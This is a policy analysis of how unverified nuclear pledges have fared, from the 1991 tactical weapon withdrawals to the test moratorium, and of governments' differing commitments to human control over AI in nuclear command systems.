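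It is hard to show that a norm has changed how states behave. The best-known example is the nuclear taboo, which *Navigating Disruption in the Global Nuclear Order* (Jaworek, Melamed et al., 2025) describes only as a "claimed" norm against using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald, who popularised the term, argued that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States did not use them after 1945 against enemies without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam. Sceptics answer that American leaders also had practical reasons for restraint, including a shortage of suitable targets.

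Finnemore and Sikkink separate the existence of a norm from its effect. The United States showed that it recognised a norm against landmines when it explained why it still needed them in Korea, but it kept the mines. A norm has an effect only if a government acts differently because of it. The most convincing evidence of an effect would be a government keeping a promise after it had become inconvenient.

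### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons on surface ships and attack submarines in normal circumstances. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The promises involved no treaty or inspections. According to Tannenwald, the two sides withdrew about 17,000 weapons from service.

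The United States completed its withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons in 1992 and destroyed the last of the weapons due for elimination in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Russia's record is less clear. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not disclosed what had happened to several categories of weapon. In 2007 a Russian general gave percentages for the cuts, such as 50 per cent in the air force. UNIDIR's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons* notes that the two sides never agreed on data and declared only proportions.

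A promise to cut an arsenal by a percentage is hard to check unless other states know its starting size. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons. Suppose Moscow had promised to halve its arsenal but only cut it from 12,000 to 10,850. It would have removed fewer than one weapon in ten, but anyone who believed the higher estimate would have thought it had kept its promise. A pledge to "strengthen" safeguards has the same weakness if nobody knows how strong they were before.

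Even so, these were the most productive of the unverified promises, largely because both governments already wanted to act. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, write that control over tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus was a chief Soviet concern. Moving the weapons to Russia made theft and unauthorised use less likely, so the withdrawals were partly a failsafe measure. Bush's announcement probably made it easier for Gorbachev to act quickly without appearing to give something up for nothing.

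Both sides also kept the option of reversing their 1991 commitments. The United States stored some warheads for naval cruise missiles until it decided in 2010 to retire them, and in 1996 Russian officials discussed reversing the commitments if NATO expanded. The restraint has since weakened further. In 2023 Russia announced that it was moving tactical weapons to Belarus, although it had said in 2005 that all of them were on its own territory. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

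Governments still offer restraint without a treaty and invite the other side to match it, as they did in 1991. After New START expired, Russia said it would hold its strategic forces steady for now if the United States did the same. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reports that a US official said he knew of no such agreement.

### Missiles aimed at the ocean

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised that by the end of May their strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at each other's countries in day-to-day operations. Russia made similar arrangements with Britain and China that year, and the United States made one with China in 1998.

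To limit the damage from an accident, the United States gave its land-based missiles coordinates in the open ocean, so that one launched by mistake would fall into the sea. But crews could restore the wartime targets in minutes or less, and satellites cannot detect which coordinates are stored in a guidance computer. The nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair also warned that a Russian missile launched by accident might automatically revert to its wartime target.

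No government has publicly renounced these pledges, and the P5 repeated them in 2022. This is weak evidence that the pledges have had an effect, because keeping them requires almost nothing of a state and a rival could not detect a breach. A promise about how warning software behaves in peacetime would have the same problem if an operator could change the setting as soon as a crisis began.

### The moratorium on nuclear tests

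The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has 188 signatories but cannot enter into force until nine required states ratify it. Most nuclear-armed states have instead stopped testing voluntarily. The United States last tested in 1992, and India and Pakistan in 1998. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. No nuclear explosion has been confirmed since 2017, the longest gap since testing began in 1945.

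The testing moratorium suits the United States particularly well. It carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, while China carried out about 45. American experts quoted by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), also points to substantial opposition to renewed testing in Congress and among the American public.

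A large nuclear test is easy to detect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network already operates provisionally, recording shock waves through the ground, sea and air, and will eventually have 337 facilities. It may miss a very small explosion, or fail to distinguish one from an earthquake or a chemical blast. A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives in 2026 to learn how to recognise such a test.

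Inspectors could often settle the question on site, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, so for now they can only practise. The head of the test-ban organisation said in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in November 2026.

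This gap in verification is now the moratorium's main weakness. In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. That department does not test warheads, and *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) found that later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not establish whether the order meant explosive tests. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a very small test at Lop Nur in June 2020. Kimball says the seismic data are inconclusive. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Washington also accuses Russia of secret tests, and that China and Russia deny the accusations.

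By late 2026 no state had openly resumed nuclear testing, but the promise not to test had become conditional. The Washington Times (2026) reported that DiNanno said Trump was prepared to resume testing. In November a Russian envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, said that tests might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would then respond, according to Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026). Rakesh Sood, a former Indian disarmament ambassador, expects India and Pakistan to test if the three largest powers do, according to APLN's *When Diplomacy Still Works* (2025).

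By Finnemore and Sikkink's standard, the norm clearly exists. Governments deny that they have tested, and justify their own threats by accusing others of having done so. But the accusations could also end it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 5 per cent chance of an ambiguous event that persuades one state to abandon the norm. The chance that the norm collapses within thirty years is:

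1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup> ≈ 79 per cent.

If the states could clear up four out of five such events, the yearly risk would fall to 1 per cent and the thirty-year risk to about 26 per cent, even if nobody became more honest.

Campaigners proposed confidence-building measures at former test sites in 2005, but some states called the idea premature. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Such visits would have been much easier to arrange before the accusations began.

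### The P5 statement of January 2022

On 3 January 2022, the leaders of the P5 jointly affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating what Reagan and Gorbachev had said in 1985. Even this sentence had been difficult to agree on. According to Tannenwald, the British disarmament ambassador struggled at a 2019 meeting to explain why Britain could not endorse it.

Seven weeks after the statement, Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Vladimir Putin warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never experienced, and then ordered Russia's nuclear forces into a special state of readiness. The statement did not prohibit threats, and it said that nuclear weapons should deter aggression, so Putin could describe his threats as deterrence. Tannenwald had proposed in 2020 that leaders also promise not to brandish nuclear weapons, but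 the P5 left this out of the statement.

Russia publicly reaffirmed the statement in November 2022, during the war. This suggests Moscow cared about appearing to accept the principle, and it may have given other governments something to quote when they criticised Russian threats. There is no good evidence that it influenced a military decision.

In a little-noticed passage of the same text, each of the five leaders said their country intended to maintain and strengthen its measures against "unauthorized or unintended use" of nuclear weapons. The P5 therefore already have a failsafe pledge, though it includes no review, deadline or report. It may also omit mistaken use, as the 1971 Accident Measures Agreement does. The second American failsafe review began the same year as the leaders' statement, but Congress had required it before the statement came out.

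### How states question each other about reactors

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a civilian treaty in force since 1996, is an alternative to both inspection and unsupported promises. Governments negotiated it after the Chernobyl accident, and it covers nuclear power stations on land. It has more than ninety parties, including every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea.

Every three years, each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations. The other parties study the report and send written questions. The parties then meet in groups in Vienna, where each country presents its report, answers questions and hears which problems the group thinks it should address. At the next meeting, the country has to explain what it has done about them. The discussions are confidential, but most countries publish their reports. The convention provides no penalties for poor safety.

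Critics say that governments emphasise their strengths and question each other too politely. Some countries also lack the staff to study dozens of long reports. Japan is the most serious example of the process failing. The convention requires an effective separation between the nuclear regulator and any organisation that promotes nuclear energy. Japan reported under the convention for years while its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, and it set up an independent regulator only in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster.

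Switzerland then proposed a binding amendment with stricter requirements for preventing and limiting large releases of radioactivity, including from older plants. In 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

The convention has nevertheless survived severe hostility. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022, and both countries were still parties at the next review meeting a year later. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that repeated technical work can gradually create habits of trust. That is a lot to expect of countries at war, but it is easier to continue a meeting with a fixed date than to arrange a new one.

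Part of this process could work for nuclear weapons. States could report on who examines their safeguards, whether the examiners also run those safeguards, how staff report faults and how often crews practise without AI. Other states could ask written questions, and a government could refuse any that touched on secrets. If it refused every question about independent reviewers for three cycles in a row, the other states would learn something from the refusals.

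Nuclear-armed states would find it harder than reactor regulators do to discuss weaknesses in detail, because a rival might exploit them, whereas a reactor's neighbours want its faults repaired. Reactor regulators also have foreign counterparts with the same job and similar training, but most nuclear forces have no independent regulator who could take part.

### What the record predicts

| Commitment | Cost of compliance | Visibility of a breach | Domestic support | Survival when relations worsened |
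|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 withdrawals | Moderate, for weapons that had lost much of their use | Partial: foreign bases more than storage sites | Strong at first, weaker later in Russia | Eroding, but without a return to 1991 numbers |
| 1994 detargeting pledges | Almost none | Almost none | Broad but shallow | Intact on paper |
| Test moratorium | Low for the United States, higher for states with few past tests | High for large tests, low for tiny ones | Strong in the United States | In doubt, with no open breach by the P5 |
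| 2022 P5 statement | Almost none | Unclear, because it prohibits no specific act | Little organised support | Reaffirmed despite nuclear threats |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Moderate: staff, reports and sometimes repairs | Moderate: a missing report or a poor answer | Regulators and a public that fears accidents | Meetings continued |

Five cases are too few to establish a firm rule, especially since the first two began during an unusual thaw between Washington and Moscow. But they suggest that an unverified norm can change behaviour when a government already has its own reasons to comply and needs an occasion to act or some reassurance. None shows a nuclear-armed state giving up an important military advantage for long on trust alone.

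A failsafe norm would therefore probably have the most effect on locks, warhead safety, staff training and reviews, because states already want these to work. It would have less effect on rules that delay a launch, such as waiting for a second sensor, because a government could secretly drop them in a crisis, as it could the detargeting pledges.

Domestic support may be the weakest point of a failsafe norm. The moratorium has defenders in Congress, and reactor safety has regulators whose careers depend on it, but few voters will notice whether a warning model has passed its tests. A new government could easily neglect the rules unless the armed forces and weapons laboratories come to regard them as part of their professional standards.

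States seem unlikely to repudiate a norm of failsafe design openly, since no government would want to announce that it was making its weapons less safe. They are more likely to neglect the norm gradually, or to accuse each other after an unexplained accident. Regular reports or meetings would make neglect somewhat easier to notice and give states a way to discuss an accusation before acting on it.

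### When a hollow pledge does harm

Some hollow pledges do little harm because nobody relies on them. Few military planners, for example, can have changed anything because of the 2022 statement. A specific promise that sounds like a technical fact is more dangerous. In the 1990s Clinton often told American audiences that Russia no longer had missiles pointed at their children. Listeners could reasonably have concluded that the danger of an accidental nuclear attack had almost disappeared, but crews could restore the targets in minutes and both countries still kept missiles ready to launch. A public that feels safe has less reason to demand harder measures, such as giving leaders more time to decide whether to launch.

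A promise of human control over nuclear weapons could mislead people in the same way. A legislator might hear it and stop asking about AI, even though the person in control saw only what the software selected. The risk is also serious inside the armed forces, where an officer might trust a warning more because the system had officially passed a failsafe review. Rivals are likely to be more sceptical than the public, but they too might relax their precautions in return for a promise they could not check.

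Governments could reduce the danger of false assurance by stating the limits of a pledge when they make it. Clinton and Yeltsin could have said that their missiles had no targets in each other's countries, that crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and that the risk of a launch on a false warning had not changed. A government that promises human control today could say which AI systems filter the information its leaders receive, or at least admit that such systems exist.

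## How close are governments to an agreed norm?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons. Their wording differs, and only some of the statements cover the AI that informs a leader as well as the leader's decision. Early drafts of the 2026 NPT Review Conference's final document included a call for human control, but the conference president removed it the day before the conference ended.

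### The pledges word by word

The broadest promise comes from a working paper that the P3 submitted to the 2022 NPT Review Conference. The Arms Control Association quotes their commitment to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Executing" covers the route from the leader to the weapon, and "informing" covers at least part of the route from the sensor to the leader. The scope of the promise depends largely on the word "critical", because each government decides for itself which actions are critical. A government might not count the work of software that discards duplicate satellite reports, although an error in that software could make one false report look like two.

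In its national report to the 2026 conference, the Trump administration dropped the phrase "all actions critical to" and promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise could now cover every step, however minor, since it is no longer limited to "critical" actions, but one person somewhere between the sensor and the president might be enough to meet it, since it no longer specifies "all actions". The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation of the old policy, which may be all that its drafters intended.

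France's 2026 report recalled the P3 commitment and added nothing to it. Britain had separately promised in June 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI in its strategic systems. That promise establishes who is in charge but doesn't specify what information they would be shown.

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, stresses that their statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the integration of AI into nuclear command systems.

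China's white paper of November 2025 is broader in scope but weaker in substance. It calls for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". A warning satellite is not obviously a weapons system, and the stated purpose leaves out mistaken use. The paper also calls for people to take "the ultimate responsibility", which is different from control, since a government can hold an officer responsible for something a machine has already done.

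Russia's 2026 report describes current practice but makes no promise about the future. In an unofficial machine translation, it states that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's leaders. If Korobushin's account of Perimeter is right, a leader who switched the system on in a crisis would arguably have played a decisive role, even if a machine later launched the missiles.

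India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This wording could cover decisions to raise alert levels or move weapons as well as to fire them. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on the use of nuclear weapons and urges all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. The NPT's definition of "nuclear-weapon state" excludes both Pakistan and India.

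Pakistan has also accepted the broader P3 wording by endorsing the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in South Korea on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The blueprint repeats the words about informing and executing decisions. The United States, Britain and France endorsed it too, but the Arms Control Association records no endorsement by the other five nuclear-armed states.

| Statement | What people must control | Could AI assess a warning with no human check? |
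|---|---|---|
| P3 paper, 2022, recalled by France in 2026 | "Critical" actions that inform or execute a decision on use | Not if the state considers the assessment critical |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Probably, unless warning systems count as weapons systems |
| American report, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Probably not, though one check might satisfy the wording |
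| Russian report, 2026 | Unclear: people play a "decisive role" | Unclear |
| Indian statement, 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Probably |
| Pakistani statement | Decisions on use | Yes, but the 2024 blueprint is stricter |

The right-hand column matters more each year. Kimball reports that in March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help to analyse and interpret large streams of data. The United States may still be keeping its promise, because analysts may check everything the software produces. But the promise does not define what counts as a check, so an officer who glances at a summary and one who goes back to the raw data could both be "in the loop".

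### Terms that Russia rejects

The obvious remedy is to agree on definitions, but Russia has objected to much of the vocabulary that other governments would use. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. However, it opposed including "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and phrases about the form and degree of human involvement in international agreements, arguing that these terms have no clear definition in international law.

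Russia has good reason to want the phrase "meaningful human control" left out. Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, worries that the United States and China could use identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy, though Jiang would address this by writing a shared definition of the phrase. A text could satisfy both by describing what has to happen without using a special term, for example that a person must approve every launch after the warning has arrived and be free to refuse.

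Russia also rejected the words "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", an objection that would be harder to meet. A state would look for these qualities when testing warning software, so Russia might accept a rule about who decides more easily than one about how well the AI has to work.

### Votes on AI in nuclear command

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly had a chance to turn these national statements into a general demand by adopting Mexico's proposed resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The assembly's disarmament committee adopted it on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of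 artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

The resolution's first operative paragraph, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands human control and oversight over the command systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. It therefore covers sensors, communications and analysis as well as the decision to launch.

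Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. According to the United Nations, the other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China abstained, and India and Pakistan presumably did too.

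The P3 thus rejected a demand that closely resembles their own 2022 promise. That promise covered control over "critical" actions, while the resolution covers whole systems. The P3 had also volunteered their commitment in their own paper, whereas a large majority of states without nuclear weapons was now demanding one from them as a step towards disarmament. Either difference could explain the votes, but the second seems more likely, because nuclear-armed states generally resist attempts by others to regulate their arsenals.

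These votes are also the closest North Korea and Israel have come to stating a public position. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from disarmament campaigners, lists both as voting no in committee. Britain and France also voted no, so the vote alone doesn't show that a government wants machines to launch its weapons.

A companion resolution on military AI in general passed the committee by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, although the United States and Russia opposed that one too. Far more governments will support a discussion of military AI than a demand about nuclear command.

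The summits on military AI have lost support since 2024. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 signed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the agreement reached at UN talks on autonomous weapons in November, leaving open whether any future rules will be legally binding.

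### Human control in the NPT drafts

The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the best recent opportunity for a common text, because all the P5 took part and a final document would have needed their agreement. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated five drafts in four weeks.

The first draft referred to human control over nuclear weapons and to several related dangers, including the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces and interference with command systems, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Elbahtimy (2026) records in *One Day To Go* that the third draft, Rev. 2, called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and for measures to reduce the risks of AI.

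On 21 May Viet issued Rev. 3, which cut the text from 93 operative paragraphs to 45. It replaced the sentence on human control with a mention of "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" in a longer list of topics. Rev. 2 had also urged the nuclear-weapon states to keep their forces at the lowest feasible levels of alert and to agree on notifications and data exchanges. Rev. 3 asked them only to "explore voluntary measures". The final draft, Rev. 4, did not restore the sentence on human control.

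Nobody has publicly identified the states that objected to the text on human control. Elbahtimy expected its deletion to satisfy states reluctant to accept binding limits on military AI, but did not name them. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the P5 worked together to remove specific commitments that would have reduced the number and importance of their nuclear weapons. This makes the P5 the most likely source of the objection. However, human control does not reduce the number of weapons, and the president was also shortening the whole document, so the text may have been cut for length.

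The conference then failed over a separate dispute about Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet withdrew the draft on 22 May without a vote. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed text.

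The sentence on human control had already been removed, so a compromise on Iran would not have restored it. The American delegation said it had been ready to accept Rev. 4. The diplomats, including those of all five nuclear-weapon states, could therefore have agreed on a document about nuclear risks that did not mention human control.

A more practical but less noticed loss was Rev. 3's plan to give each of the P5 a session at future review conferences to answer questions about its national report, with a UN office collecting the questions in advance. States question one another about reactor safety in a similar way, and other governments could have used the sessions to ask who checks the output of a warning model. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China opposed splitting up the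 document. The next review conference is in 2031, with a preparatory meeting in 2028.

### Talks in October and November 2026

The P5 have had their own forum since 2010, and France now chairs it. It brings together senior officials or technical experts, but never heads of government. *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026) cites diplomats who said the members met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. None of the five governments has publicly described what they discussed.

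In April the French foreign minister listed the subjects France wanted the P5 to take up: measures to reduce strategic risks, a halt to producing material for nuclear weapons, the test-ban treaty, and talks on strategic stability. The list did not include AI or failsafe measures, but both could come under strategic risks.

A dispute over nuclear tests dominated the same week. On 8 October Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, repeated the accusation that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test in 2020. Diplomats described his presentation as confrontational. On the same day Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, told a General Assembly committee that the United States was "obsessed with absolute strategic advantages", according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA*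 (2026). Chinese officials also denied a CNN report that they had proposed mutual visits to nuclear weapons laboratories.

Six weeks later Trump, Xi and Putin, the presidents of the three largest nuclear powers, met in Shenzhen, China. On 19 November they announced that their countries would hold talks on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement contains no steps for limiting arsenals or managing nuclear risks.

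Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls the result of the 80-minute meeting "useful but woefully insufficient" and points out that the P5 already had a dialogue. The result achieves very little as a disarmament measure, but it could be more useful for a failsafe norm because officials from all three countries now have instructions to discuss nuclear risks, with an open agenda. Xi also did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China joins arms control talks, though this may have been a courtesy to guests rather than a change of policy.

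The United States and China had already agreed on something more specific in September, when Xi visited Washington. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting. The American account announces a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese account includes the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". That sentence covers all AI, so it is much wider than the Biden–Xi statement, but it does not mention nuclear weapons. The next exchange of views was due by November. Lonergan describes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, since neither side can verify or enforce them.

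### Who is asking whom to do what

Most current proposals come from outside government. Jiang and Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at the American think tank Brookings, wrote the US–Chinese proposal, *Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, 2026). Both belong to a US–Chinese expert dialogue that has met since 2019. In the Rome appeal of July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts called for preventing the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations. Kimball, who spoke at the meeting that produced the appeal, proposed further steps in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

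The newest official proposal came from Britain on 30 November 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

| Proposal | Who would act | What they would do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
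| P5 failsafe statement | The P5 | Jointly support failsafe measures | Experts from Grandview and partner organisations support it; France did not list it for the P5 |
| Brookings paper | United States and China | Stop AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking command systems by itself; open a military hotline for AI incidents | Neither government has endorsed it |
| Rome appeal | Governments, with help from AI developers | Prevent "reckless integration" by treaty | Six nuclear-armed states opposed a non-binding resolution in 2025 |
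| Kimball's steps | The major nuclear-armed states | Make a formal, ideally binding commitment to human control; hold technical talks on "firebreaks" | No sustained talks |
| P3 statement, May 2026 | The P5 | Discuss strategic stability, transparency and the monitoring of nuclear tests | China had already rejected an American proposal for such talks |
| Manchester Compact | The G20 | Agree on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks | A British aim for 2027 |
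| Perry World House project | Researchers, for now | Find measures that Washington and Beijing might accept | Launched in November 2026 |

Some of the Brookings proposals have an advantage over most rules about AI in nuclear command because they concern what a state does to its rival. A government cannot see its rival's warning software, but it has some chance of noticing an intrusion into its own. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang would forbid AI to attack such systems by itself, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

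Both versions would still allow attacks ordered by a person, which could do just as much damage. The victim might also be unable to tell whether a person or a malfunctioning program was responsible. A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command systems would avoid that question. The armed forces would probably find it harder to accept, because many American command systems also serve conventional forces, which makes them tempting targets in a conventional war.

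Jiang's hotline is meant to let one side explain that an AI operation was accidental or unauthorised, but Chinese officials did not answer American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. The hotline will have the same problem unless both governments authorise certain messages in advance, as Washington and Moscow do for missile launches.

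The two governments also assign responsibility for these issues differently. China's foreign ministry handles AI and nuclear weapons in one arms control department. In Washington, several agencies share responsibility for AI policy, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the talks that prepared the September agreement. An AI dialogue between a finance ministry and a foreign ministry could easily leave out the officers who run nuclear warning systems.

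Kimball's "firebreaks" would be automatic barriers in command systems that block AI actions leading towards nuclear escalation. They are attractive for software that moves forces or selects targets. But an enemy might learn how to trigger a firebreak inside a launch system, and the same objection applies to a self-destruct device in a missile.

Perry World House has not yet proposed particular measures. It argues that AI in nuclear forces may be a better subject for cooperation than either AI or nuclear weapons alone, since worry about military AI has created momentum that arms control lacks. The NPT drafts are evidence against this, because they kept general language on risk reduction but dropped human control. The research centre's other observation is better supported: governments have readily disavowed machines that launch weapons by themselves, but have not formally renounced them.

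The Manchester Compact would reach six of the nine nuclear-armed states, because the P5 and India belong to the G20. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not. None of the compact's announced subjects is specific to nuclear forces. Britain would also have to explain its 2025 vote against a resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems.

### Which step could come first?

When New START expired in February 2026, no limits remained on American and Russian strategic weapons. Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits after it expired, but Trump declined. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, wants a new kind of arms control that includes China, but no negotiations had begun by December. A plan that required new limits before safeguards would therefore have no starting date.

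A failsafe commitment does not have to wait for an agreement on arms limits, because it does not depend on how many weapons each side has. China has refused to discuss numbers while its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, but that disparity is no reason to refuse talks about false alarms. The danger is that the three countries' leaders might present such talks as a substitute for limits.

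Starting with a treaty among all nine nuclear-armed states would be the most ambitious option, but also the least promising. States that voted against a non-binding demand are unlikely to accept a binding one soon. Negotiators would also have to agree on how to describe the four nuclear-armed states that fall outside the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state.

Starting with Washington and Moscow would cover the two largest arsenals. The Biden administration held three meetings with Russia on strategic stability before breaking off the dialogue over the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the two governments have not resumed it. They could still use the 1971 Accident Measures Agreement to discuss false alarms caused by software, but the war makes it politically difficult for both to agree to talk. The dialogue announced in Shenzhen may give them an easier opportunity.

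The United States and China have more to build on. In 2024 they both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they have agreed to set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel. They could extend the 2024 statement to cover the information behind that decision, or agree that a false nuclear alarm counts as an incident that one side must report. But this relationship is fragile as well. The two countries last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Meetings that depend on good relations will probably stop when the next dispute begins, so a fixed annual date would be more useful than an ambitious agenda.

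The P5 could issue a joint statement on human control at any time, since each has already made one alone. Their private forum has advantages over the NPT conference because Iran is not a member and nobody there would demand concessions from the five. However, China and Russia might agree only to the narrow formula about the decision to use weapons. The P3 would then have signed a weaker commitment than their 2022 one, and other governments might treat it as the standard. A clause stating that the joint text does not replace stronger national commitments would reduce that risk.

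National declarations face the fewest obstacles, because a government can issue one without anyone else's consent. The United States could explain what "informing" means in its promise, for example by stating that a person compares every AI warning with data from a separate sensor before the warning reaches the president. Britain and France could do the same, and so could India and Pakistan, without raising the question of their status under the NPT. China and Russia would not have to copy them, but their officials would have a specific sentence to accept, amend or reject when the P5 next met.
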